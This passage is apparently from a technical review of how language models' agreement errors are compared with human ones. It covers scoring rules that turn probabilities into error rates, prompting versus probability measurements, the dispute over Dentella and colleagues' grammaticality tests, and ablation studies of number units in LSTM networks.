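Lakretz and colleagues suggest that occasional lapses of attention caused some of the errors people made even on the easy successive sentences. Subtracting one condition from another does not fully remove the effect of lapses. Suppose people stop attending on 10% of trials and answer "correct" on half of those. If attentive readers would miss nothing in one condition and 40% in another, the measured miss rates will be 5% and 41%, and the difference will shrink from 40 percentage points to 36.

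Participants' behaviour also changes over hundreds of trials. Haskell, Thornton and Macdonald (2010) found evidence that speakers' agreement depends partly on the agreement constructions they have met before, so an experiment full of unusual sentences could alter the behaviour it is measuring. Participants may get better at the sentences, or just learn how often to answer "incorrect". Randomising the order of trials prevents one condition from getting all the late, well-practised ones, but the averages still describe practised readers. Some comprehension experiments avoid these practice effects by giving each person a single critical sentence.

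Speed matters because in normal reading people can often avoid errors by taking more time. The Italian students couldn't slow down on a difficult verb or go back to the subject, so any difficulty had to show up in their answers or in how quickly they pressed the key. Staub and colleagues found in their first experiment that slower readers detected somewhat more errors (a correlation of 0.32), but in their second the correlation was practically zero. Differences in reading speed between people are evidently a poor guide to how much any one person would gain by slowing down.

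### Why reading times can disagree with error rates

Slow reading and frequent errors, which researchers often treat as two measures of the same difficulty, can go in opposite directions when a sentence contains a violation, because noticing the violation is what slows people down. Staub and colleagues found that readers spent about 750 to 800 milliseconds longer on a sentence when they noticed the wrong verb than when they missed it, and much of that extra time went to rereading. Sentences in which they missed the wrong verb took no longer to read overall than correct ones.

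On those missed trials, readers slowed down by around 30 milliseconds at the verb and the word after it. Staub and colleagues tested whether the verb's lower probability could explain this delay. They estimated that probability with the English LSTM from Gulordava and colleagues, and it averaged about 0.18 in the correct sentences and 0.02 in the incorrect ones. They used the ordinary sentences to estimate how much improbable words slow reading. The predicted delay was large enough to account for the observed one.

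An average reading time therefore mixes trials in which readers noticed the violation with trials in which they did not. One group noticed 21.7% of violations and slowed down by about 750 milliseconds each time, which gives an average delay of about 160 milliseconds. A second group noticed 35.5% and slowed down by about 790 milliseconds each time, which gives an average of about 280. The longer average delay makes the second group look as if it had more difficulty, even though it made fewer errors.

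Reading can also slow down without any loss of accuracy. Wagers and colleagues found that people read plural attractors a little more slowly than singular ones, though plural attractors hardly affected their acceptance of grammatical sentences. Lakretz and colleagues discuss a memory model that predicts longer processing times on inner verbs. This prediction agrees with their finding of more errors there, but they caution that a processing time cannot be converted directly into an error rate. In their data, "difficulty" means how often people failed to report a violation under these conditions, not how much effort it took to detect one.

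### Testing the differences between conditions

Each student judged 180 sentences with a number violation, but these judgments are not independent pieces of evidence. A careless student makes errors in every condition, and some sentences are harder than others for everyone. Lakretz and colleagues therefore used mixed-effects logistic regression, with participants and items (the individual sentences) as random factors. If p is the probability of a miss, a model for the two verbs of a nested sentence could be

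log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ × mismatch + b₂ × inner + b₃ × mismatch × inner + participant + item

"Mismatch" is 1 if the two subjects differ in number, and "inner" is 1 if the violation is on the inner verb; each is otherwise 0. The interaction coefficient, b₃, is how much larger the effect of a mismatch is for the inner verb than for the outer one. The participant and item terms raise or lower the prediction for each person and sentence. The regression treats these people and sentences as samples from larger populations, so its conclusions can extend to others. It can also let the effect of a mismatch vary from person to person.

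Huang and Ferreira warn that a participant term does not measure response bias. In a regression on incorrect sentences alone, a participant may miss few errors because they detect them well or because they object readily, and the term combines the two. Staub and colleagues included correct and incorrect sentences in one regression, so they could estimate separately how often people objected overall and how much an actual error changed that rate.

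The left side of the equation is the logarithm of the odds of a miss (the log-odds), so whether there is an interaction depends on differences in log-odds, not percentage points. Suppose a mismatch raises misses from 2% to 10% on the outer verb and from 30% to 50% on the inner verb. The effect is larger on the inner verb in percentage points (20 against 8), but larger on the outer verb in log-odds (1.69 against 0.85), because the odds of a miss rise more than fivefold on the outer verb and just over twofold on the inner verb.

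Lapses can then make the interaction almost disappear. With the 10% lapse rate from before, the four miss rates become 6.8%, 14%, 32% and 50%, and the effects in log-odds become 0.80 and 0.75. A network has no lapses of attention, so its interaction could differ from people's even if it had the same error rates as attentive readers.

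## Turning a model's probabilities into an error rate

People in these experiments say a verb or press a key, but a language model only gives probabilities. The researcher has to decide which probabilities count as an error, and two reasonable rules can give very different error rates for the same network and sentences.

### Two rules for scoring a verb

Suppose a model has processed "the key to the cabinets". The researcher picks two forms of a verb, such as "is" and "are", and looks up the probability of each as the next word. Under the winner-takes-all rule, the model makes an error whenever

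p(wrong) > p(correct)

The error rate is the share of items on which this happens. Linzen and colleagues introduced the rule in 2016, and Lakretz and colleagues used it to calculate the error rates they compare with those of the Italian students.

Another rule takes account of how far apart the two probabilities are, by rescaling them so that they add up to 1:

P(correct form) = p(correct) / (p(correct) + p(wrong))

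Arehalli and Linzen use this renormalised probability in what they call the one-sample linking function. They treat the model as if it chose between the two forms in a single random draw, so its expected error rate on an item is 1 − P(correct form). The formula gives this rate directly, without any actual sampling.

Suppose that on every item in a test, the model gives the correct form a probability of 0.012 and the wrong form 0.015. The winner-takes-all error rate is 100%, and the one-sample error rate is 0.015 / 0.027, or about 56%. Swapping the two probabilities changes each by only 0.003, but it lowers the winner-takes-all rate by 100 percentage points, to 0%, and the one-sample rate by about 11, to 44%.

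In this example, the two verb forms have a combined probability of only 0.027, so the model gives over 97% of its probability to other words. Neither rule takes this into account. Arehalli and Linzen justify this by citing theories of speech production in which speakers first choose a verb and then mark it as singular or plural. Their linking function covers only the second step. Human experiments have a similar gap, since Bock and Miller couldn't score completions like "disappeared".

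### Between one draw and many

Arehalli and Linzen point out that the two rules are the ends of a spectrum. A researcher could take several draws from the model's rescaled probabilities and treat the more frequent form as the model's answer. One draw gives the one-sample rule, and as the number of draws grows, the result approaches winner-takes-all.

| Probability of the wrong form (rescaled) | 1 draw | 3 draws | 101 draws | Winner takes all |
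|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 10% | almost 0% | 0% |
| 56% | 56% | 58% | 87% | 100% |

They suggest that people under time pressure may behave like a model with few draws, and people proofreading without a time limit like one with many. They also hope that an intermediate number of draws would bring models' error rates closer to human ones. Under the one-sample rule, their LSTMs often made errors on more than half of the trials with an attractor, while people stayed below 15%. But the table shows that extra draws reduce errors only on items where the correct form is already more probable and increase them on the others, so extra draws alone can't bring the models' error rates in line with people's.

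The choice of rule can also create or remove an interaction. Suppose a mismatch between the two subjects raises the rescaled probability of the wrong form from 5% to 40% on the outer verb and from 30% to 60% on the inner verb, and all items behave alike. Under the one-sample rule, the mismatch raises errors by similar amounts on the two verbs, 35 and 30 percentage points. Under winner-takes-all, it has no effect on the outer verb and raises errors on the inner verb from 0% to 100%. Real items vary, which makes the jump less abrupt, but a researcher who finds an interaction under winner-takes-all should check whether it also appears under the one-sample rule.

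### What "below chance" means

Lakretz and colleagues' network did worse than chance on the inner verb of long nested sentences, which means it assigned the wrong form a higher probability than the right one on more than half of the items. The margin could have been large, or as small as 0.015 for the wrong form and 0.012 for the right one.

A score far below 50% shows that a network systematically prefers one answer. When Lakretz and colleagues switched off a few units in their Italian networks, accuracy with a plural subject and a singular attractor fell to around 10%, because the networks now gave the singular verb the higher probability in most cases. Michaelov and Arnett's transformers had a similar bias towards the singular early in training. The mirror-image condition, with a singular subject and a plural attractor, helps to show whether such a preference is a fixed default or a response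 to one of the other nouns.

Comparing a winner-takes-all percentage with a human one is therefore risky. If people miss 30% of violations in some condition, a model that gives the wrong form a rescaled probability of 30% on every item has an error rate of zero under winner-takes-all, but matches the human rate under the one-sample rule. I would trust a comparison more if it held under both rules.

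Even then, both rules describe a choice between two verb forms, whereas the Italian students saw one verb and had to notice whether it was wrong. A closer match to their task would be to classify a verb as a violation whenever its probability falls below some threshold. This rule would produce false alarms as well as misses, so a researcher could calculate d′ for the model too.

### Surprisal and reading times

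For reading times, researchers usually turn a probability into surprisal:

surprisal(wᵢ) = −log₂ p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

Surprisal is measured in bits, and halving a word's probability adds one bit. A verb with a probability of 0.18 has a surprisal of 2.5 bits, and one with 0.02 has 5.6 bits. Arehalli and Linzen cite evidence that reading time rises roughly linearly with surprisal, so each extra bit should add about the same number of milliseconds. In ungrammatical sentences, they measure attraction as how much a plural attractor lowers the surprisal of a wrong verb, such as "were". This measure predicts a difference in reading time but doesn't give an error rate.

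The scoring rules are closely related. If d is the surprisal of the wrong form minus that of the correct one, then

P(correct form) = 1 / (1 + 2⁻ᵈ)

Winner-takes-all uses only the sign of d, the one-sample rule converts d to a number between 0 and 1, and surprisal analyses use d or its parts directly. The choice among them matters most for accurate models. If the rescaled probability of the wrong form falls from 1% to 0.1%, the one-sample error rate falls by only 0.9 percentage points, but d rises by 3.3 bits.

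Surprisal also has limits as a linking function. Staub and colleagues' results show that average reading times depend partly on how often people notice a wrong verb, which surprisal alone doesn't predict.

### Where variation comes from, and what counts as a participant

Repeating a trial with the same network adds nothing, so the variation has to come from somewhere else.

A model's error rate varies with the test items and the choice of verbs. Arehalli and Linzen used only "is" and "are" in their simulations of sentence completion because these verbs are common and go with nearly any subject. They repeated one experiment with a wider range of verbs to check that the results were similar. The random starting weights, or seed, also matter, so Arehalli and Linzen trained five networks of each kind and Lakretz and colleagues worked with twenty. With chat models, the wording of the prompt adds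 more variation.

Consistent results across items suggest that the same network would behave similarly on new sentences of that type, but only results from several seeds show how other networks with the same design and training would behave. Arehalli and Linzen therefore treat both items and networks as random factors in their statistical analysis, much as psychologists treat items and participants. Their outcome is a probability for each item instead of a right or wrong answer, so they use beta regression, which is designed for values between 0 and 1.

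Treating each seed as a participant probably understates how much people vary. Arehalli and Linzen compare training several networks to group-level analysis in psychology, but their five networks were trained on exactly the same text, while five people have read and heard different things all their lives. The networks were also almost equally good at predicting words, with perplexities between 66.73 and 67.13. Changing the training text made more of a difference. Networks trained only on the *Wall Street Journal* lacked the asymmetry between singular and plural subjects that networks trained on Wikipedia showed.

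Alternatively, one network could represent a population, since many people wrote its training text. Its probabilities would then predict the share of people who give each response. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue for comparing models with the full distribution of human responses. They distinguish human-level performance, which matches people's accuracy, from human-like performance, which also matches their errors and disagreements. They gave 117 people items from nine AI benchmarks, mostly about social and moral judgement, and found that people agreed with the official answer only 69.7% of the time on average.

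Grammatical agreement has clearer right answers than morality, but how errors are distributed across people still matters. An error rate of 30% could mean that everyone errs on 30% of trials, or that 30% of people always err and the rest never do. A single network's probability of 0.3 is consistent with both. Researchers can tell them apart in human data if each person responds several times.

### Asking the model instead

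Researchers can also ask a model which sentence is better, as they would ask a person. This became common with chat models, which are trained further to follow instructions (instruction tuning). *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) tested whether prompting gives the same result as reading the probabilities directly. For agreement, the direct method compares the probabilities of "is" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". A prompt might instead present those words as the beginning of a sentence and ask the model which word probably follows. To answer well, the model has to interpret the question and report the answer, in addition to handling the grammar of the sentence.

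They compared the methods on six models, ranging from one with 80 million parameters (adjustable weights) to versions of GPT-3.5. The tasks were predicting a word, choosing the more plausible of two words, judging a sentence on its own, and choosing between two sentences. The direct method nearly always did best. Models that performed above chance did better when comparing two sentences side by side than when judging one at a time. Answers correlated more weakly with the direct measurements as the task or prompt became less like ordinary word prediction.

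Hu and Levy suggest that a model's probabilities may correspond to its competence, and its answers to its performance. Arehalli and Linzen instead connect winner-takes-all scoring with competence and one-sample scoring with performance, although both methods use the same probabilities. I find Hu and Levy's version more useful for interpreting a failed prompt, but neither version establishes that a network has a separate body of grammatical knowledge. A safer conclusion is that a wrong answer to a question about grammar doesn't show that the model's word predictions lack the grammatical distinction.

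### The dispute over 80 sentences

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, relied on prompts and reached a much more negative conclusion. They tested eight grammatical phenomena, including agreement attraction and centre embedding (one clause nested inside another), using five grammatical and five ungrammatical sentences for each. They asked two versions of GPT-3 (davinci-002 and davinci-003) and ChatGPT, "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" Each model judged each of the 80 sentences ten times, for a total of 2,400 answers.

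Accuracy was 59.0% for davinci-002, 55.6% for davinci-003 and 57.0% for ChatGPT. The models answered "yes" 74.7% of the time, and none beat chance on the ungrammatical sentences overall. They did so only on agreement attraction. The models also changed their answers, giving the less frequent one an average of 1.84 times in ten repetitions, where the maximum is five. Eighty English speakers, ten for each phenomenon, answered the same question. They were much more accurate than the models on ungrammatical sentences and became more consistent with repetition. Dentella and colleagues concluded that these models could not serve as models of human language ability.

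Signal detection theory separates a model's sensitivity to grammaticality from its readiness to say "yes". For davinci-003, the percentages of correct answers and of "yes" answers imply that it accepted about 95% of the grammatical sentences and 84% of the ungrammatical ones. That gives a d′, the measure of sensitivity, of about 0.6, compared with about 0.5 for the other two models. All three were therefore poor at distinguishing the sentences, though not completely insensitive, and they differed more in their readiness to say "yes" than in sensitivity.

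The changing answers are weaker evidence, because chat systems usually choose words partly at random and Dentella and colleagues used the default settings. If a model has a fixed 70% probability of answering "yes", two successive answers will differ 42% of the time. Dentella and colleagues acknowledge the randomness, but think it should change only the wording of an answer, not whether it is "yes" or "no". That is a fair demand on a tool people rely on, but the changing answers do not show that the underlying probabilities are unstable.

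Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, rescored the same materials. For each sentence, they wrote a counterpart that differed only in the grammatical feature being tested, and checked whether davinci-002 and davinci-003 gave the grammatical version a higher probability. The models were at or near 100% on everything except centre embedding, where people were only 47.1% accurate. The surprisal difference within a pair also predicted how many people had accepted the sentence, with correlations of −0.74 and −0.67. (They are negative because people accepted less surprising sentences more often.)

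They also questioned the answer key. Some of the sentences marked ungrammatical used "themselves" for one person. One group of participants rejected these sentences and another accepted all of them, so an average of the two would describe neither group. And 43% of people accepted sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which Dentella and colleagues had also marked as ungrammatical.

Finally, Hu and colleagues noticed that the people had to press one of two keys, while the models could answer freely. When they gave the models the human instructions, to answer C for correct or N for not correct, the bias towards "yes" disappeared in every model except davinci-002. The two older models remained near chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 were more accurate than people, even when scored with the original answer key.

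Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, objected that the rescoring was a different test, because it compared two sentences whereas people had judged single ones, and because less than half of its sentences came from the original study. They argued that if surprisal reflects grammaticality, some threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The best threshold they found classified only 60% of sentences correctly for davinci-002 and 58% for davinci-003, almost the same as the accuracy of the prompted answers. They also criticised Hu and colleagues for comparing human judgements with model probabilities, even though Hu and Levy had warned that judgements and probabilities are different measures in models. They disputed the coding of answers too, quoting "I will be meeting with John and Karen C", which Hu and colleagues had counted as a correct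 C.

Leivada and colleagues are right that near-perfect accuracy on pairs can't be compared with human accuracy on single sentences. In a matching human test, people would choose between the same two sentences. But the test with identical instructions doesn't have this problem. Unless many answers were miscoded, it shows that the failure was specific to particular models and a particular way of asking, rather than general to language models.

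### Why a single threshold fails

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain why a threshold on sentence probability should work badly even for a model that has learned the grammar. In their account, a writer has a message and expresses it either grammatically or with an error. The probability of a sentence s is then

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

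The sum runs over all messages m and both values of g (grammatical or ungrammatical). A grammatical sentence with an unlikely message can therefore be less probable than an ungrammatical one with a likely message. For example, GPT-2 gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people rarely write about several moons.

Comparing two versions of the same message solves this problem. Suppose writers make an error with a small probability ε, and K different errors are equally likely. The probability of the message, P(m), is a factor in the probability of both versions, so it cancels in their ratio. The grammatical version is then about K/ε times as probable as a version with one particular error. With ε = 0.01 and K = 10, the ratio is 1,000 to 1. The probabilities of two unrelated messages can easily differ by far more.

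They tested the account on about 280,000 English and Chinese sentence pairs. As predicted, the probabilities of the two sentences in a pair rose and fell together, and the differences between them correlated with differences in human ratings. When they ignored the pairing, grammatical and ungrammatical sentences overlapped heavily. Correcting for sentence length and word frequency didn't separate them well either. One such correction, SLOR (the syntactic log-odds ratio), is

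SLOR(s) = (log P(s) − Σ log p(wᵢ)) / N

where p(wᵢ) is the overall frequency of each word and N is the number of words. One of their finer predictions, that probabilities should match human ratings less well when the two sentences differ more in meaning, held in English but not clearly in Chinese.

So we would expect Leivada and colleagues' threshold to fail whether or not the model distinguishes grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. But people can judge a sentence without seeing its counterpart, and comparing probabilities doesn't show that a model can do the same. Agreement tests avoid much of the difficulty because the words before the verb are identical and only the verb's number changes, but they still have to account for one verb form being more common than the other.

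### Newer models and hidden probabilities

The advantage of probabilities over prompts is shrinking, and in some cases prompts now work better. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, tested seventeen instruction-tuned models with 0.6 to 35 billion parameters on where emphasis belongs in a sentence. If someone asks who Phil gave a book to, "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is a good answer and "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is odd. The test used 282 such pairs, each with emphasis marked in eight different ways, such as capitals and italics.

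Pasternak compared sentence probabilities with two kinds of prompt, a choice between sentences A and B and a yes-or-no question about each sentence. For the choice, every pair appeared in both orders, to cancel any preference for answering "A". For the yes-or-no question, the model was right about a pair if

log P(Yes | good) + log P(No | bad) > log P(Yes | bad) + log P(No | good)

This rule cancels a model's general tendency to say "yes". A model passes if it answers "yes" with 95% probability to a good sentence and 84% to a bad one, even though it would usually accept both. With the earlier scoring, the same model would be wrong about most bad sentences.

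Sentence probabilities beat chance in all seventeen models, and in the smaller ones they also beat the prompts. But in the three largest Gemma 4 models, Google's open models, at least one version of the A-or-B question did much better than probabilities. Pasternak's explanation is that these models rarely use emphasis unprompted, so any sentence containing it is improbable and the difference between good and bad placement is hard to detect. When random symbols replaced the usual emphasis marks, probabilities lost proportionally more accuracy than the A-or-B question, which supports this explanation. Models also don't usually write long nested sentences about sons, girls and fathers, so probabilities might have the same problem with those, but Pasternak didn't test that.

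Better scores on prompts don't show that a model's answers reflect its probabilities. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song (2025) tested 21 open models and found high accuracy both with prompts and with direct probability comparisons. But a model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a very similar model. Pasternak compares the two methods to speaking and understanding, and suggests that neither is the single correct measure of a model's language ability.

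With many commercial models, researchers cannot obtain the probabilities of arbitrary words. OpenAI removed this option from one of its models two days before Hu and Levy's paper was accepted. Researchers then have to estimate the error rate by asking the same question many times and counting the wrong answers. If the true error rate is 20%, ten answers give an estimate with a standard error of 13 percentage points, and a hundred answers reduce it to 4.

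The count also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. At a temperature of 1, a model draws words in proportion to their probabilities, as in the one-sample rule. At 0, it always picks the most probable word, as in the winner-takes-all rule. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.012 and 0.015, the error rate for a choice between the two forms is 56% at a temperature of 1, 61% at 0.5 and 100% at 0. A study that reports an error rate from sampled answers without giving the temperature therefore omits part of its scoring rule.

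A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and the probability of its final word depends on those steps. Once it has written that the subject is "key" and therefore singular, the probability of "is" will be close to 1, but in another run it might identify the wrong subject. To estimate the overall error rate, the researcher therefore has to repeat the whole process, including the reasoning. Because the model can work through a sentence before answering, it is better compared with Staub and colleagues' students with the sentence on paper than with someone who sees each word for a quarter of a second.

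## Nested agreement in an LSTM, in transformers and in Italian speakers

Gulordava and colleagues showed that an LSTM trained only to predict the next word usually gets agreement right, but they did not show how. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues examined the internal workings of the English version of that network in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019).

### Switching off one unit at a time

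The English network has two layers of 650 units, and each unit's activation is a single value that changes from word to word. Lakretz and colleagues ablated each of the 1,300 units separately: they fixed its activation at zero, retested the network on agreement, and then restored the unit. If the subject's grammatical number were stored across hundreds of units, ablating any one of them should hardly affect the network's accuracy.

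Two units mattered a lot. The table shows the share of sentences in which the network preferred the correct verb form, with 600 sentences per condition. "Little change" means a loss of less than 10%.

| Example | Intact network | "Singular unit" off | "Plural unit" off |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy greets the guy | 100% | little change | little change |
| The boy near the cars greets the guy | 87.2% | 54.2% | little change |
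| The boys near the car greet the guy | 92.0% | little change | 48.0% |

Removing the singular unit reduced the network's accuracy to chance on sentences with a singular subject and a plural attractor, and removing the plural unit did the same for sentences with a plural subject and a singular attractor. No other unit consistently had such an effect.

On the Wikipedia sentences that Linzen and colleagues collected, switching off the plural unit lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but switching off the singular unit made little difference. Someone who tested the network only on sentences from real texts could have missed the singular unit's role.

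### How a unit remembers a number

Each LSTM unit has a memory cell, whose value C changes with every word:

new C = f × old C + i × candidate

The candidate is a value between −1 and 1 that the network computes from the current word and its own previous state. The forget gate, f, and the input gate, i, are values between 0 and 1 that the network also recomputes at each word.

To carry a subject's number to a distant verb, an LSTM unit has to clear its cell at the subject and store the new value, so its forget gate drops towards 0 and its input gate opens. The input gate then closes so that later nouns can't overwrite the value, and the forget gate rises and stays close to 1 to preserve it. Any loss compounds with each word, so a cell keeps 94% of its value over six words if the forget gate is at 0.99, but only 12% if it is at 0.7. Just before the verb, the output gate opens and the stored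 value affects the prediction, raising the probability of all singular verbs or all plural ones.

Lakretz and colleagues recorded the gates of both units and found this sequence, except that the input gate stayed slightly open for one word after the subject. They speculate that this helps with compound nouns, where the second noun carries the number.

The gates need a signal that the verb has not yet arrived, and a third unit probably provides it. The researchers found this unit separately by looking for activity that tracked sentence structure. Its activity stays positive from the main subject onwards and changes sign only at the main verb, even when another clause comes in between, and it has unusually strong connections to both number units. This is the best evidence that the network does more than store the first noun in the sentence.

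The network still handled simple sentences after every ablation, so it must also record number in some other way. To find out how, Lakretz and colleagues left out the two number units and trained a simple classifier to read the subject's number from the activity of all the others. The classifier worked for a few words but became systematically wrong when a second noun with a different number appeared, because these short-range units now carried the second noun's number.

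### Twenty Italian networks

A single network might have developed this arrangement by chance, so for their Italian study Lakretz and colleagues repeated the ablations on Gulordava and colleagues' Italian network and on 19 others they had trained from different random starting weights.

No single unit was as important in Italian as in English. In Gulordava and colleagues' network, removing the most important unit lowered accuracy from 94% to 75% with a plural subject and a singular attractor, and from 98% to 95% in the reverse case. Lakretz and colleagues then ranked all 1,300 units by how much damage removing each one alone did, and removed the top one, the top two, and so on up to ten. With a plural subject and a singular attractor, average accuracy fell to chance after two units, about 0.15% of the network, were removed, and every network reached chance within three removals.

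Ranking units by removing them one at a time could miss two units that hold the same information, because removing either alone would do little harm. But such units would also have kept accuracy up after the top two or three were removed, and accuracy fell.

Without their number units, the networks defaulted to singular verbs, which are correct for singular subjects. Ablation therefore gives much clearer evidence about how these networks store plural number than about how they store singular number.

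In 19 of the 20 networks, the most important unit had the same gate pattern as in English. Seven of these networks used one unit for both singular and plural subjects, with positive values for one and negative values for the other, and the rest had a unit that responded only to plural subjects. The researchers also tested gender agreement between Italian nouns and adjectives ("il bambino è bello", "la bambina è bella"). Removing three units brought average accuracy on gender to 56% in one mismatched condition and 52% in the other. In Gulordava and colleagues' network, the main units for gender and number were different.

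They did not look for the structure-tracking unit in Italian, because they lacked the materials. They infer that something similar must exist, since the Italian networks handle long-distance agreement well.

### One store and two subjects

Recordings from the top unit of the Italian network show why the network handles successive sentences easily. In "The son says that the girl next to the father loves the farmer", the unit's value returns to around zero after "says" and then encodes whether the second subject is singular or plural.

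In "The son that the girl next to the father loves avoids the farmer", the unit is still holding the number of "son" when "girl" arrives. In the recordings, it kept that number until "avoids", even when the inner subject and verb had a different number. The second most important unit did the same less reliably, and the third did not carry number across the sentence at all, so no unit was left to hold the number of "girl". An older model of sentence processing, the augmented transition network, had a similar difficulty. As Lakretz and colleagues explain in their 2020 review, it stored a word for later use in a register called HOLD, and it was unclear how one register could store two words at once.

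This account implies what should happen at the inner verb of a long nested sentence in each of the eight number conditions. The letters in each condition's label give the number of the outer subject, the inner subject and the attractor, in that order. The long-range units carry the number of the outer subject and the short-range units carry that of the attractor, but the verb has to agree with the inner subject.

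| Condition | Correct inner verb | Long-range units favour | Short-range units favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSS | singular | singular | singular |
| SSP | singular | singular | **plural** |
| PSS | singular | **plural** | singular |
| PSP | singular | **plural** | **plural** |
| PPP | plural | plural | plural |
| PPS | plural | plural | **singular** |
| SPP | plural | **singular** | plural |
| SPS | plural | **singular** | **singular** |

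Bold marks the wrong number. In PSP and SPS, both kinds of unit favour the wrong verb form, so the network should perform below chance there. In a short nested sentence, the inner subject is the most recent noun, so the short-range units carry the correct number and can compensate for the long-range units. The network should make relatively few errors on the outer verb in both cases, because the long-range units store its number until the verb appears.

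A larger network would not necessarily do better. Lakretz and colleagues argue in the review that sentences with two long dependencies are so rare that training does little to make a network dedicate more units to them, and they report that networks of different sizes all ended up with a similarly small number of these units. In Lakretz (2021), *Can RNNs learn Recursive Nested Subject-Verb Agreements?*, six types of recurrent network learned an artificial language in which sentence length and nesting depth could vary separately. All six generalized to longer dependencies than those in their training data, but none generalized systematically to deeper nesting, not even those with a built-in stack, a form of memory designed for nested structures.

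### Two predictions about people

Lakretz and colleagues then asked what would follow if people, like the network, had only a small store for grammatical number. According to the 2020 review, a single unit in the network could correspond to more than a million neurons, so a small store in people could still involve many cells.

They made two predictions about nested sentences whose two subjects differ in number:

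1. In long nested sentences, people will make more errors on the inner verb than on the outer one.
2. People will make more errors on the inner verb when the inner dependency is long than when it is short.

The first prediction contradicts the intuition that distance causes errors, because the outer subject is always farther from its verb than the inner subject is. The second depends more on the details of the network. It assumes that a separate short-range memory takes over when the main store is full, and that this memory fails when there is an extra noun.

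The table compares the Italian network with the students. A "mismatch" means that the two subjects differ in number.

| | Italian LSTM | Italian students |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in successive sentences | almost none | few, but clearly more than zero |
| Effect of a mismatch in successive sentences | very small increase (p < 0.001) | not significant in short ones; p = 0.06 in long ones |
| Effect of a mismatch in nested sentences | more errors on both verbs (p < 0.001) | more errors on both verbs (p = 0.003 for the outer verb of short sentences, p < 0.001 for the rest) |
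| Larger effect on the inner verb than on the outer one | yes (p < 0.001) | yes (p = 0.02 in short sentences, p = 0.008 in long ones) |
| Larger effect on the inner verb when its dependency is long | yes (p < 0.001) | not significant |
| Inner verb of long nested sentences | worse than 50% | better than 50% (p = 0.028) |

The first prediction held. In people and in the network, a mismatch between the subjects raised errors on both verbs, and raised them more on the inner verb. A tendency to overlook errors in the middle of a sentence can't explain this, because it would also affect sentences with matching subjects. But theories of human memory can also explain more errors on inner verbs, so the result does not show that people have a store like the network's.

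The results did not confirm the second prediction. Students made more errors on the inner verb when its dependency was long, but a mismatch did not have a significantly larger effect in that case.

Lakretz and colleagues call the two error patterns "remarkably similar". That is fair for the first four rows of the table, but the network and the students differ in the last two, which cover the sentences the experiment was designed to test.

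### What the missing length effect can show

A result that isn't significant may mean that there is no effect, or that the experiment was too small to detect one. With five trials per person in each cell, the second is a serious possibility.

Testing the second prediction means comparing four error rates: those for inner verbs in short and long sentences, each with matching and mismatching subjects. If people miss 20% of violations with matching subjects and 45% with mismatching ones, and each rate comes from one cell of 275 independent responses, the estimated interaction has a standard error of about 5.4 percentage points. The experiment would then have an 80% chance of detecting a true interaction of about 15 points, or about 11 points if each rate combined two cells. It would probably have detected an interaction as large as the network's, but it could easily have missed one of 5 or 10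 points.

The experiment could also easily have missed the effects that did reach significance. If the true interactions between mismatch and verb position were exactly as large as estimated, an identical experiment would find the interaction significant only about 64% of the time in short sentences and about 76% of the time in long ones. Its failure to find another effect is therefore weak evidence that the effect doesn't exist.

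The regression's log-odds scale may also obscure an effect. If a mismatch raised misses from 10% to 30% in short sentences and from 20% to 50% in long ones, the regression would show almost no interaction.

To show that people and the network differ, a researcher has to compare the size of the effect in people directly with its size in the network, with a margin of error for each. The effect can be significant in one and not in the other even if the two don't differ.

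So the students' results are compatible with either no length effect or a moderate one, but they count against the very large effect that the network's mechanism produces. The errors in short sentences also count against such a mechanism in people. If people had a dependable short-range memory to fall back on, short nested sentences should have been fairly easy for them, yet a mismatch still raised errors more on the inner verb than on the outer one. The safest reading is that nesting two subjects is hard for people, with no clear evidence that the difficulty depends on a division between long-range and short-range memory.

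### A difference of degree or of kind

When the two subjects of a long nested sentence differed in number, the network usually chose an inner verb that matched the outer subject. The students did better than 50% on this verb, and the test by Lakretz and colleagues probably understates their margin over chance, because people who guess in a violation-detection task have no fixed miss rate.

The researchers consider two interpretations. People may have a truly recursive procedure, which handles each new level of nesting in the same way as the last and stops only when memory runs out. The network has no such procedure, because it handles the outer and inner verbs of a short nested sentence by two different mechanisms. Or people may have the same kind of limited store as the network, but with room for two long dependencies instead of one.

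People also fail when sentences are nested deeply enough. "The dog that the cat that the mouse bit chased ran away" is grammatical, but hardly anyone can follow it without practice. The network account predicts the most agreement errors on the middle verb, "chased", because the long-range units track the outermost subject and verb and the short-range units track the innermost, leaving no units for the middle pair. According to Lakretz and colleagues' review, networks trained on an artificial language with deep nesting do make the most errors on the middle verb.

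The review also notes that English speakers tend to accept the ungrammatical sentence "The patient who the nurse who the clinic had hired met Jack", which lacks a verb for "the nurse". The missing verb is the middle one, so the middle dependency seems to be the weakest in people too. But forgetting that a verb is due is a different error from giving it the wrong number, so a proper test would measure agreement on all three verbs.

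Limited training could also explain the network's failure. Lakretz and colleagues reply that the network learned from about 80 million words, while children hear fewer than 30 million in their first three years. But the students were 23 years old on average, and at the same rate they would have heard up to about 230 million words, in addition to everything they had read. The researchers' stronger reply is that long nested sentences are rare both in the network's training text and in ordinary language, so neither the network nor the students had much practice with them.

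The number store does not explain everything the network does, either. In the review, Lakretz and colleagues report that the English network's error rate was 22% higher on sentences like "The boy that the mother likes is smiling" than on ones like "The boy that she likes is smiling". People also find the version with the pronoun easier. A store that holds only "singular" or "plural" cannot explain the difference, since "the mother" and "she" are both singular.

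### Three extra words and the transformers

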